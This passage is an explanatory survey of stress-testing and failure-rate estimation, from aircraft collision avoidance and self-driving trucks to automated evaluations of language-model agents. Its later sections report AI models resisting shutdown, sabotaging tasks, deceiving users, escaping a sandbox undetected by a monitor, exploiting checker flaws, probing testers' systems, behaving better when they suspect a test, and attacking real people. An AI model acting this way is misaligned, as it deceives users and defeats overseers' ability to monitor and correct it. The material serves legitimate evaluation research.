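- −*m* if the run ends without a failure, where *m* is the miss distance, such as the closest approach of two aircraft;
- log *p*(*d*t | *x*t) at each earlier step, where *d*t is the disturbance and *x*t is the state of the simulation.

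Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one.

The penalty for missing, *R*, has to be large enough that the agent prefers failing runs to safe ones. Suppose *R* is zero, a failing run has a total log-probability of −40, and a safe run has −10 but misses by 20 metres. The failing run's total is −40 and the safe run's is −10 − 20 = −30, so the agent prefers the safe run.

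### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues developed the method while testing prototypes of ACAS X, which is planned to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or level off about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision.

ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not read. Their agent therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the disturbances. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the agent could return to a promising moment by replaying the run from the start. It used Monte Carlo tree search to choose which moments to revisit.

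The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Otherwise they flew according to a statistical model based on radar recordings. The search looked for likely behaviour that led to a near mid-air collision, and found such behaviour in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters began in situations likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the search then chose the disturbances, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

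In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots responded. The aircraft instructed to climb then started climbing from below the other one.

A more important failure involved three aircraft. The systems exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. In the failing encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction about their climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

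Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and rewarded the agent when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. The other system's success suggests that the failure was avoidable, as a reference policy's success does in a regret-based search. The evidence is slightly weaker than in that kind of search because the disturbances could differ once the two simulations diverged.

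### A commercial truck

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and reported that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search. But most later studies used simple driving models that crash easily. Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied the method to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026).

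In one simulation, a car and a truck come together in one motorway lane, and the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The study compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a diffusion model to generate error sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30% and retrains the model on those.

| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log-probability | Average squared collision speed |
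|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 165 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 115 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but they tended to follow similar patterns, a problem called mode collapse. They were also much less likely than the collisions from DiFS, although the method is meant to find likely failures. The agent had learned to add rightward errors before the collision, when only leftward errors were needed. In a trial of different penalties for missing, raising the fixed part from 500 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 45% to 96% but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360.

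Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have taken more braking than the truck could manage. They attributed the other five to the planner. They also sorted the stress-testing collisions into three groups by error pattern and computed a typical pattern for each. These typical patterns caused collisions in every scenario the team tried, which gives engineers specific error patterns to investigate.

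### Likely failures and severe failures

Adaptive stress testing gives the same reward for a scratch and a fatal crash, so the search may converge on minor collisions. In the truck simulations, severe collisions were less likely than minor ones.

The most likely failure isn't always the most important. Suppose a minor collision happens once in 100,000 trips and does one unit of harm, while a severe one happens once in 10 million trips and does 1,000 units. The severe collision causes ten times as much harm per trip on average. A tester can allow for this by counting only collisions above a certain speed as failures and searching for the most likely of those.

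Some methods leave probability out of the reward. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that manages drone traffic, using a reward based on risks such as collisions and unfinished missions. A separate module filtered out faults that broke its safety rules. Their method found vulnerabilities eight times as efficiently as expert-guided testing, but its reward does not show which ones would occur most often.

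### From a likely failure to a failure rate

The probability of the most likely failing sequence cannot show how often the system fails, because the probabilities of many less likely sequences can add up to more. For example, a sequence with a probability of one in a million causes a failure once in a million runs on average, while 10,000 sequences with a probability of one in a billion each together cause a failure once in 100,000 runs, ten times as often.

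The direct way to estimate the failure rate is to draw tests from *p* and count the failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of 10^−*r* with an error of about 10% requires 10^(*r*+2) runs, which produce about 100 failures. A system that fails once in 100,000 runs therefore requires ten million runs.

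Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester draws tests from another distribution, *q*, that produces more failures, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*d*)/*q*(*d*) over the failing runs

where *N* is the total number of runs. Suppose a robot crashes only when a person steps into its path and its sensor cuts out in the same run. The first event happens in one run out of 1,000 and the second, independently, in one out of 100, so the robot crashes once in 100,000 runs. The tester raises these chances to one in two and one in five:

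| | Person steps out | Sensor cuts out | Both (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, *p* | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/100,000 |
| Altered tests, *q* | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Weight, *p*/*q* | 1/500 | 1/20 | 1/10,000 |

In 1,000 altered tests, the robot crashes about 100 times. Each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. The typical error is about 10%, the same as ten million ordinary runs would give.

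The estimate is correct on average for any *q* that can produce every failure that *p* can. Corso and colleagues explain that the ideal *q* would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in ordinary use. Every run would then have a weight equal to the failure rate, so a single run would be enough to calculate it. But constructing this *q* requires already knowing the failure rate.

### How a poor choice of q hides failures

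Suppose the robot has a second kind of failure, which happens in four runs out of 100,000 in ordinary use but only one in a million under *q*. The true failure rate is now five in 100,000. The second kind has a 99.9% chance of never appearing in 1,000 altered tests. If it doesn't appear, the tester sees about 100 failures with equal weights and reports, with 95% confidence, a rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the true rate.

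If the second kind does appear once, its weight of 40 raises the estimate to about 4%. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but almost every estimate is too low. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that this can happen when failures lie in two separate regions and *q* concentrates on one of them. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that the measured error can look small even when the user is making a serious mistake.

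Corso and colleagues recommend watching for large weights, which suggest a poor *q*. This doesn't help if the runs with large weights never occur. A safer choice is to draw half of the tests from *p*, which keeps every weight below 2. One failure of the second kind would then add at most 0.2 percentage points to the estimate instead of 4. But the chance of seeing such a failure in 1,000 tests would still be only about 2%, so the tester also needs to search for different kinds of failure.

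### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Finding a good *q* usually requires examples of failures, which are rare in a reliable system. Corso and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which uses near misses instead. It draws some tests, fits *q* to the worst of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The method needs a score, such as robustness, to rank the tests.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) knew only whether each run passed or failed. After 300,000 training runs, one of their systems, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs. They therefore used the falls of earlier, weaker versions from the same training to build a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure, *f*, from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

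To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the system on the one with the highest *f*, and repeated this until the system failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions from *p*, kept each with probability √*f*, and weighted the failures to correct for this selection. The square root is the best choice when the same starting conditions can lead to either failure or success. With it, conditions that fail 1% of the time are kept a tenth as often as conditions that always fail, instead of a hundredth as often.

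The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, for the humanoid and a simulated racing car.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
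| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The predictor helps much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure, because an estimate requires sampling every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million ordinary runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid, which is strong evidence that the predictor had not missed a common kind of failure.

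The method assumes that the final system fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training introduces a new fault, the predictor may direct the tests away from it. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and relying on the random tests' result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Making ordinary traffic more dangerous

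In traffic, *q* has to cover many decisions by many vehicles. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step, so small differences between *p* and *q* compound. If they differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) limited this problem by changing the behaviour of one selected vehicle, and only at critical moments. At those moments, a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Most of the time, the surrounding vehicles behave as in recorded traffic.

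Training this network is difficult because almost all driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no crash is near and joins the rest together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 altered runs, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary ones. The weighted results matched the ordinary crash rate. Reaching a precision of about 30% took 91,000 altered runs on average, instead of 190 million ordinary ones.

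Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each. The simulation results are more convincing because they could be checked against 234 million ordinary simulated runs. Nobody can repeat a track test that often, and so few runs could easily miss a kind of crash that the altered traffic seldom produces.

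They had a similar problem during development. When the network trained on data from its own changing distribution, the altered traffic caused more and more crashes, but the weighted estimate was too low. They corrected this by drawing the training data from a fixed distribution.

### What recent methods add

Several newer methods try to cover more kinds of failure or give better guarantees. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) builds *q* from several distributions and adjusts them as results come in. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a limited number of runs. Such a guarantee needs some limit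 on the weights, because a sample can otherwise miss an important failure entirely.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs from language models. Its *q* is a copy of the model with slightly altered parameters. Training pushes the copy towards the rare output, and pulls it back towards the original when the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' predictor, this method needs no examples of failures, but it does need a training signal that indicates progress towards one.

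They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. They also changed how such methods are judged, reporting the error that 95% of estimates stay within, because an average error over a few repetitions can look good when it misses the rare, very large errors. On the smaller of their two models, the reported error was about a factor of 16 for the rarest events. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to give an exact failure rate.

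### What if the assumed probabilities are wrong?

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate under *p*, so any error in *p* carries over to the estimate. If the robot's sensor actually cuts out in one run in 20 instead of one in 100, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and running more tests won't correct the error.

Estimates of rare failure rates are especially sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed error exceeds five standard deviations in one direction, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than assumed, failures are about 50 times as common. Recordings of ordinary use contain few extreme events, so they may not reveal the mistake.

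The model can also make failures look more common than they are. Lee and colleagues found near misses in which a pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft. They judged these even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings about nearby traffic that real pilots receive. Feng and colleagues modelled vehicles and road layouts but not the weather, so their crash rates don't account for icy roads.

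Warner and colleagues treat *p* as an upper limit so that they don't have to measure the sensor's errors. They reason that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This is plausible for random errors like those in their model, which are drawn separately at each step. But a badly calibrated sensor could make smaller errors that all point the same way for several seconds, which might be more dangerous.

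Another response is to calculate the highest failure rate over a range of plausible distributions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) presents an efficient way to do this for all distributions within some distance of *p*, which the tester must choose. The method requires the failures to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two failing tests also fails. Driving failures often don't meet this condition. For example, a car may crash if it swerves left or right but not if it goes straight.

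A simpler check reuses the recorded runs with different assumptions. If the sensor may cut out in one run in 20, the tester changes the weight of each crash from 1/10,000 to 1/2,000 and gets the new rate without running another test. This works as long as *q* produces enough of the failures that matter under the new assumptions.

Comparisons between systems can be more reliable than the rates themselves. Lee and colleagues report tests of TCAS and a later version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters:

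| Encounters in the set | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | The same, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The rate for ACAS X varies by a factor of more than 100 across the three sets of encounters, but it is lower than the rate for TCAS in all of them. A tester who is unsure of *p* can be more confident in a ranking that holds under several assumptions than in any one of the rates.

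## How are hard tests generated for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. Suppose a shop uses one to handle complaints. The agent must close each complaint, and it must never refund more than £200 without a manager's approval. This is a reach-avoid specification, but the parts of the test are very different from a robot's:

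| | Robot crossing a room | Agent handling complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | a formula about positions and times | a description in words |
| Test, *d* | obstacle positions | a simulated situation, including the customer's messages and the results of the agent's actions |
| Score of a run | robustness, computed from distances | a mark from another language model, called the judge |
| What the system could do | equations of motion | no equivalent |

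The last row describes the most troublesome problem. A tester can calculate how fast a robot could safely approach its goal, but has no equation for the best outcome an agent could reach with an angry customer. Measures such as *M* and the drivable area therefore have no counterpart for language-model agents, and testers usually show that a test is solvable by producing a solution. They also usually lack a probability model of the situations, so the share of generated tests that an agent fails is not its failure rate in use.

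Researchers can write hard tests by hand, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that such tests take a long time to build and may soon be useless, because they can leak into the training data of new models or the models can become too capable for them. In late 2025 Anthropic released Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools that generate tests automatically. Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, and Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs.

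### From a description to a score

To use Bloom, a researcher describes a behaviour in words and chooses settings such as the length of the conversation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the rest of the work into four stages, each carried out by a language model:

1. **Understanding.** The model expands the description into an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
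2. **Ideation.** It writes scenarios that should bring the behaviour out. Each includes the situation, the simulated user, and the instructions and tools that the tested model will have.
3. **Rollout.** It runs the scenarios, playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's actions.
4. **Judgment.** The judge scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. A second judge summarises the whole set.

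The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7.

Rollouts are reactive tests, so the same description may lead to different conversations for two models. A run stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. Bloom can also give every model identical prompts, but only in tests with a single question and answer.

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models from several developers: resisting shutdown, favouring themselves when acting as neutral judges, encouraging a user's delusions, and sabotaging a long task. They generated three sets of 100 runs for each behaviour in each model, a total of 19,200 runs. In the sabotage tests, the instructions told the model to pursue a harmful goal in secret, so those scores show whether a model can and will follow such an instruction, not whether it would sabotage a task on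 its own initiative.

All four scores cover only the "avoid" half of a specification. An agent that refused to deal with any complaint would look perfect because it would never break the refund rule. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or whether a model really finished its task. A tester who cares about both halves needs to check the task separately, for example with a program that looks up whether the complaint is closed.

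### Looking for behaviour that nobody has described

Petri starts from short instructions for a scenario. An "auditor" model simulates the user and the tools. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, much as the search for near misses between aircraft replayed a run up to a promising moment. A judge then scores the transcript on many kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic first applied Petri to 14 models with 111 sets of instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. By January 2026, Petri had 181 sets. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each of two auditors ran every set once on each model, and three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models of that time. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action that nobody had requested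 and then misrepresenting it.

These scores are mainly useful for comparison. Anthropic explains that the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out a behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary.

The third version of Petri incorporates Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company.

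### How reliable is the judge?

A judge's score is an opinion, unlike a robot's robustness, which anyone can recalculate. To check the scores, Gupta and colleagues rated 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had several models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75.

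This is good agreement, but it comes from only 40 transcripts, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues note that the two Claude models had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's prompts by looking at those models' mistakes. A rank correlation would also stay the same if a judge scored everything two points too high, which would matter for a cut-off at 7. The team therefore compared low, medium and high scores directly, and found the best agreement at the two ends of the scale.

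Having a model judge the same transcript repeatedly catches only some errors, because the model can make the same error each time. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when scoring the same transcript five times, while GPT-5's scores varied widely.

The judge's errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent breaks the refund rule in 1% of runs. If the judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, the measured violation rate is about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the flagged runs are false alarms. An automatic search makes this worse, because scenarios that cause the judge to flag a run wrongly score as well as scenarios that cause the agent to break the rule.

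The information available to the judge also matters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns monitors, which are models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning while it works. The figures here come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In one experiment, AISI told models to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

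Bloom's judge has an easier task than this monitor because it is given the behaviour to detect. But a judge that works well on older models may miss more of what newer models do.

### Can the tests find a known fault?

Bloom's rates can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows how often a real model misbehaves. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave models ten known quirks, such as flattery or growing more upbeat as a conversation goes on. They ran 50 tests on each quirky model and 50 on the ordinary version, and repeated this three times. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for every quirk except self-promotion, which was just as common in the ordinary model.

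This was a fairly easy test because the quirks came from instructions in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, rather than from training. Those instructions used the same description of the quirk that Bloom received, although the judge could not see them. A fault that arises by accident in training might be weaker, appear only in unusual situations, or not match anyone's description.

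The results also depended on which model ran the conversations. With most models in that role, the increasingly upbeat version scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the gap was about one point. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

Test settings can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues compared how strongly four Claude models favoured themselves under different settings. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all of them, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the amount of reasoning the testing model used.

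### Generating tasks of a chosen difficulty

Other generators test the "reach" half, whether the system can do the task. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that treats writing a benchmark as a search. A language model proposes topics and writes questions on them, other models answer, and the results guide the next proposals. The search favours topics that are important as well as difficult, since otherwise it could drift into obscure trivia. Models made 22% more errors on its questions than on existing benchmarks.

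The generator needs the correct answer to a question that other models get wrong. AutoBencher gives the question-writing model material that the tested models do not see, such as an encyclopaedia article. The question-writing model can then write a question that it could not have answered without that material.

A simpler approach is to generate many tasks, run a model several times on each and keep those with an intermediate success rate, much as Mitsides and colleagues did with game levels. This removes most tasks that are trivial or impossible, but also some hard tasks that the model happens to fail every time.

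Behavioural tests are also least consistent when average scores are middling. Gupta and colleagues ran each Bloom scenario five times, and scores varied most in these scenarios because small differences in the conversation could push the score up or down.

### When a broken task passes for a hard one

Neither success rates nor item response theory can distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, and selecting for difficulty increases the proportion of broken tasks. For example, if a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are broken and another 50 are sound but too hard for the model, broken tasks make up 5% of the full set but half of the tasks that the model always fails.

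For software tasks, the standard safeguard is a reference solution, which is a witness in the same sense as Bogdanov and colleagues' satisfying assignment. The tester runs the solution in the same environment as the agent and confirms that the checking program accepts it. The tester should also confirm that the checking program rejects the untouched starting files, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.

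A task can be unfair even if the reference solution passes. Suppose the checker looks for a file called *report.txt*, but the instructions never mention that name. The reference solution passes because its author knew the name, while an agent that does the work correctly but picks another name fails. As with the T-mazes, the agent lacks information that the reference solution uses. The tester can catch this by asking someone who has seen only the instructions to attempt the task.

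Filtering by success rate also misses tasks that are broken only some of the time. If a task depends on a server that is down half the time, a competent agent will pass about half of its runs, and the task will appear to be of ideal difficulty.

Faults in a task can also make it look easier than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a programming task whose checker had known flaws. The model exploited them by doing an unusual amount of the work outside the function the checker measured.

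An impossible task can still reveal how an agent treats the rules. AISI accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that no model could solve it. One model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A solvable version of the test might not have exposed this serious fault.

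### What if the agent suspects a test?

A language model can detect that a situation looks artificial and act differently because of it, so its test score may not reflect how it behaves in use. A robot's motors, by contrast, work the same way whether an obstacle is a real crate or a cardboard box that a tester put there.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 suggested that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, as 凤凰网 reports, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Counting written remarks may also miss some cases, because models can do some reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill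 and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

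Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 always suspected a test while being tested but never in real use, a tester would underestimate its cheating in this environment by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and changed one line in one environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

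Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose of the test substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line identified the benchmark as a test of behaviour, not just as a test. An agent may ignore a warning that it would respect at work if it thinks the test measures programming skill, and may be unusually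 honest if it thinks the test measures honesty.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test it was taking. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. A good result deserves more caution, because the model may have guessed what the tester wanted to see.

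### Making the tests more realistic

Testers could discard every run in which the model says it might be in a test. When Gupta and colleagues filtered Bloom's runs for test awareness and other flaws, the elicitation rate rose slightly. But for a model that mentions a possible test in 96% of runs, discarding those runs would leave only 4%, probably from atypical scenarios.

Petri 2.0 is designed to make the agent less likely to suspect a test. A second model checks each of the auditor's messages, and the auditor rewrites any that seem implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47%. Some clues have to stay, because a scenario may need to give the agent unusual authority or conflicting goals to test the behaviour.

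The realistic scenarios were also weaker tests in one respect. Anthropic had moved the opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggest that some did not notice the opportunity. A lower score may therefore mean that the agent chose not to act or that it missed the opportunity.

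A more thorough remedy is to test the agent inside the software that people use. According to Meridian Labs, its Petri add-on, Dish, does this by giving the tested model its real instructions and tools and having the auditor act only as a human user would. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried a similar idea on programming tasks, giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models gamed the tasks did not change significantly. Either the artificial setting had made little difference to this behaviour, or the improved tests were still too easy to recognise.

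Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, is the most direct way to check whether the results carry over, but it requires records that usually only the developer has. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring misses situations that have not yet come up in use, so those still require generated tests.

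## How can a given test be shown to be hard for a given system?

The claim that a test is hard can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The best evidence is a witness, which others can check without trusting the tester or the program that generated the test.

| Claim | Witness |
|---|---|
| The system can fail this test | A recording of one failing run |
| The system usually fails it | Repeated runs, made after the tester chose the test |
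| The test is solvable | A controller that passes it |
| It is harder for this system than most tests | The system's results on a random sample of tests |
| It is the hardest test for this system | A statement about every allowed test, such as a complete list of results or a proof |

Most testers cannot prove that a given test is the hardest one for their system. If there are few tests and the simulator always gives the same result for the same test, the tester can run them all. Otherwise the tester needs a proof that takes the controller into account. Corso and colleagues warn that someone who can only run the system may need a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of runs to prove that no failure exists. Finding the hardest test with certainty is no easier, because the result of that test would also show whether the system can fail any test.

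A proof that a test minimises *M*, the fastest progress that any safe command allows, doesn't establish any of the five claims by itself.

### How many random tests does a comparison need?

Suppose a tester draws *N* tests at random and hopes to include one of the hardest 1% for the system. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing this group, so all *N* draws miss it with probability 0.99^*N*. By the same argument, the hardest of *N* random tests lies in the hardest fraction ε with confidence

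1 − (1 − ε)^*N*

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, *N* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 tests are enough.

| Group the tester wants to reach | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 10% | 29 | 66 |
| Hardest 1% | 299 | 688 |
| Hardest 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The tester can use the same calculation to check a test from any other source, such as a barrier method or a language model. Suppose the system does worse on the proposed test than on any of 299 random ones. If more than 1% of all tests were at least as hard as the proposed one, the chance that the random sample included none of them would be less than 5%. The tester can therefore place the proposed test in the hardest 1% with 95% confidence. This works only if the tester chose the proposed test without looking at the random sample.

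Like any estimate from random testing, this one requires independent draws, so the tests cannot come from a guided search. "The hardest 1%" means 1% of the distribution the tester draws from, not 1% of the situations the system encounters in use.

The guarantee covers only a test's rank, so the worst of 299 tests might be a light scrape even when the hardest 0.1% contains head-on collisions. The required number of tests doesn't depend on how many parameters a test has, but this can be falsely reassuring. With ten parameters, the region where every parameter is in the top half of its range makes up only 1/1,024 of the test space, and a sample of 299 tests has about a 25% chance of including at least one test from that region.

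### Using the worst of 500 runs

In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) use this calculation to evaluate a controller. They record the robustness of *N* random runs and take the lowest value. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all such runs will score no lower.

They tried this on three simulated robots that had 30 seconds to reach their goals while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. For ε = 2.75% and a confidence of 99.9999%, the formula requires 496 runs, and they made 500. The lowest score was 0.0103, a pass by about a centimetre. Of 20,000 fresh runs, only 0.13% scored lower. They then repeated the procedure 50 times, and the share of runs below the lowest score never exceeded 1.14%. With six robots and the same number of runs, it never exceeded about 1.5%.

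The 99.9999% confidence rests on the proof. Fifty repetitions are far too few to check it, but they illustrate how much the conclusion can vary between samples. In one repetition, the lowest score was −2.26, so the tester could conclude only that at least 97.25% of runs would score −2.26 or higher, which does not assure safety. The first sample, from the same robots, contained no failures.

Each run had its own random starting positions, goals and noise, so the percentages are shares of runs, not of tests. A test the robots fail half the time contributes half as much to the failure rate as one they always fail.

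For some stronger claims, no number of runs fixed in advance is always enough. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) concerns systems that move between a finite number of states with unknown probabilities. It proves that the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence do not determine how many samples a tester needs to certify that the system will eventually reach its goal with probability 1, because progress may depend on a very rare event. For example, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching its goal at each step will almost surely reach it eventually. But there is a 99% chance that it won't do so in the first 10,000 steps, in which case a tester can't distinguish it from a system that never will.

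### Tests that look hard by luck

Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 tests, so no test is harder than any other. If the tester runs each test once, the robot will fail about 100 of them. One failure doesn't show that a test is hard, because the robot would pass 90% of reruns. Even if the tester runs every test three times, the robot will on average fail one of the 1,000 tests all three times, and a tester who reports only that test will report a failure rate of 100%.

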